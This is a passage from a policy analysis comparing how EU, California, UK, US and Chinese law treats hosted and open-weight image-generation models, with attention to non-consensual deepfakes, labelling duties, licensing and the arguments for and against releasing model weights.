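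### What the comparison can establish

The Oxford figures cover tools, the Grok figures cover public pictures, and the IWF's figures cover illegal material its analysts found. None of them shows what share of all images from open-weight or hosted models is abusive.

If every download in the Oxford study led to one sexual picture, the total would be five times the Center's estimate for Grok. If one download in ten did, the total would be half the estimate. One person might have made thousands of pictures from a single file. Nobody has observed how the downloaded files were used, so the Oxford and Grok studies can't show which form of release causes more harm.

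They do support two narrower conclusions. Hosting does not prevent mass abuse if the provider leaves out basic safeguards, and once X introduced some, the number of abusive pictures posted publicly fell within days. No developer could have done the same for downloaded copies of FLUX.1. The figures also don't reflect that Grok's pictures reached a large audience at once, while pictures made at home harm fewer people until somebody shares them.

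### European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them. It counts a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough test, which is that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video from text is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

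training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

A 1024 by 1024 picture takes about 4,096 tokens in many current image networks. A model with 20 billion parameters, such as Qwen-Image, would pass the threshold after training on about 200 million pictures of that size, counting repeats. One with 5.6 billion, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein, would need about 730 million. The threshold is only a guide. A network that just enlarges pictures would not be general-purpose, however much computing its training used.

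The developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare these documents unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely, and its developer publishes the weights and information about the design. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, limit the scale of use, or require a separate commercial agreement. Ideogram 4.0 would fail because its weights are licensed only for non-commercial use. Krea 2 would probably fail because businesses with more than $1 million in revenue need a paid agreement. Qwen-Image-2512,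 which uses the Apache 2.0 licence, could pass. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide image generation systems have had to mark the output in a form that software can detect. This rule has no open-source exemption. Older systems had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

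This duty falls on the provider of a system, and a file of weights alone may not count as a system. A developer could argue that the system begins when somebody adds a decoder, a program and a user interface. The duty would then fall on whoever assembled those parts, possibly a small company with no influence over how the model was trained.

Also since 2 December, the Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate or sexual pictures of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers must include adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection, before they put a system on the market. These two safeguards work well on a server but don't reliably persist when someone else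 runs the weights in a different program, so it is unclear what a developer of downloadable models must do.

Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible a day after the EU ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### California

California's AI Transparency Act applies to any company whose image, video or audio generator has more than 1 million monthly users and is publicly available in the state. Under amendments from 2025, its main duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The company must offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. It must also put a hidden disclosure in each picture that gives the company's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day.

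If the company licenses its system to others, the contract must require them to keep the hidden disclosure working. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This is difficult under Apache 2.0 because its copyright licence is irrevocable. A large developer that wants to publish weights in California therefore has a legal reason to choose a more restrictive licence, though it may be able to argue that the law doesn't apply because a published file doesn't have monthly users.

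From 1 January 2027, the act also covers websites that let Californians download a generator's weights or source code. These sites must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures. The word "knowingly" protects a site that does not know how an obscure model behaves, but it offers less protection for well-known older models. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai may therefore have to decide whether they can keep offering Stable Diffusion 1.5.

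### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

Sharing an intimate image without consent, including one made with AI, was already an offence in Britain. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create such an image or ask someone else to, according to Ofcom. Possessing intimate or sexual pictures of children is illegal whether or not they are artificial. These offences apply whether someone uses a website or runs a model at home.

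Newer offences cover "nudification" tools, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on four sections of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that deal with them. The guidance's description suggests that Parliament was targeting purpose-built software, such as a LoRA for undressing people, more than general models that someone could misuse. Platforms have separate duties, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

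American federal law focuses on publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, websites that carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't make it a crime for an adult to generate a fake of another adult and keep it private, and the removal rule doesn't cover the LoRA used to make the images.

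Federal law is stricter about children. It prohibits computer-generated sexual images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child and sexual images altered to show an identifiable child. Banning purely invented images raises constitutional questions. In the Wisconsin case, a judge dismissed one charge in February 2025 because it concerned private possession of obscene material at home. The other charges continued, and the government appealed.

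China has the most detailed labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025. Online services must put a visible label on AI pictures that could mislead people, and add metadata that identifies them as AI-generated and names the provider. Social platforms must check uploads for this metadata and label suspected AI content. A user can ask for a picture without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of this for at least six months. The rules apply to services for the public in China. They mostly don't apply to a company that uses Qwen-Image only for internal drafts, but the company must declare any AI pictures it posts online.

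### Who must act?

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a popular image model, a website distributes them and a furniture shop runs the model. The table lists the main duties each has where these laws apply.

| | Developer | Download site | Furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Copyright policy and training summary for a general-purpose model, and technical documents if the licence isn't open-source | Respond to reports of illegal content | Disclose deepfakes, and perhaps mark all its output |
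| California | Hidden disclosures and licence terms, above 1 million monthly users | From 2027, don't knowingly offer systems without disclosures | Keep the hidden disclosure working if the licence requires it |
| UK | Don't make or supply a nudification tool | Don't supply one, and remove illegal content that users share | Don't create intimate images without consent |
| US (federal) | No general duty to add safeguards | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Don't publish intimate images without consent |
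| China | Label the output of any public service it runs | Check and label AI pictures that users post | Declare AI pictures that it posts |

The AI Act's definition of a deepfake includes a realistic picture of an existing object or place that would falsely appear authentic, so it would cover some product pictures but not a cartoon of a chair. In Germany, if the shop puts a real chair in an invented living room and presents the result as a photograph, it may have made a deepfake and need to say so.

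The shop might also count as the provider of its own system. Under the AI Act, a company can become a provider by developing a system and putting it into service for its own use under its own name. Using an unmodified program would probably not make the shop a provider, but the answer is less clear if it has combined weights, a LoRA and its own software. A program that marks pictures automatically would be a sensible choice. If the shop paid for a hosted API, the API's provider would have to add the machine-readable mark, but the shop would still have to disclose any deepfakes.

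Training the LoRA would not normally make the shop responsible for the underlying general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. A catalogue LoRA needs a tiny fraction of that.

### The case for restricting release

The argument for keeping a powerful image model hosted is that publishing it can't be undone and the people who bear the risk haven't agreed to it. A woman whose neighbour makes sexual pictures of her on his own computer may never find out, and if she does, she has no provider to report him to. The misuse of Grok, a hosted model, doesn't refute this argument, because X's restrictions reduced the abuse once they were in place.

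The usual reply is that anyone who wants to make such pictures can already use Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, so withholding the next model takes more from honest users than from abusers. People who make this argument judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach to open-weight models in general. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

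That reply is strong for a model about as good as those already available, but weaker for one much better at editing photographs of real people. This may be why the increase in celebrity models after FLUX.1 matters so much to this debate. Instead of keeping everything on its servers, a developer could filter its training data more strictly or publish a version that can't edit photographs.

### The case for open weights

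Supporters of open weights can point out that a closed model makes everyone depend on its owner's judgement. Grok's owner made a poor decision, and millions of pictures followed. Outsiders could not correct the model and had little access to study it. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual images, a problem on X that went well beyond Grok. With open weights, independent researchers can test whether a safeguard works, and schools or clinics can keep private photographs off a company's servers.

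They can also argue that the law should target abusive acts and tools built for abuse, as British law increasingly does, because most people who download a general model never harm anyone. Download sites are a practical place to intervene. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that these sites require evidence of consent for models of real people and ban repeat offenders. Removing one account's 975 uploads would have reduced the number of celebrity models on Civitai by almost 3%.

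The law is hard to enforce. Police can prosecute someone for making a picture at home only if they learn about it, and by then the victim may already have suffered. Even large public services have proved hard to regulate quickly. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ruled on X eleven months after the flood of pictures. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules before it has enforced its existing ones. Slow enforcement weakens both the case for relying on criminal law to control open weights and the assumption that a model is safe because a company hosts it.

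The available evidence best supports measures that persist or that apply at a visible point, such as careful filtering before publication, rules for download sites, and working safeguards on any public service, whichever kind of model it runs. A general ban on publishing image weights would be harder to justify, because it would certainly hinder researchers and small firms while leaving older models in circulation. The case for withholding a particular model is much stronger when its developer's own tests show that it would make abuse substantially easier than it is with models people can already download.
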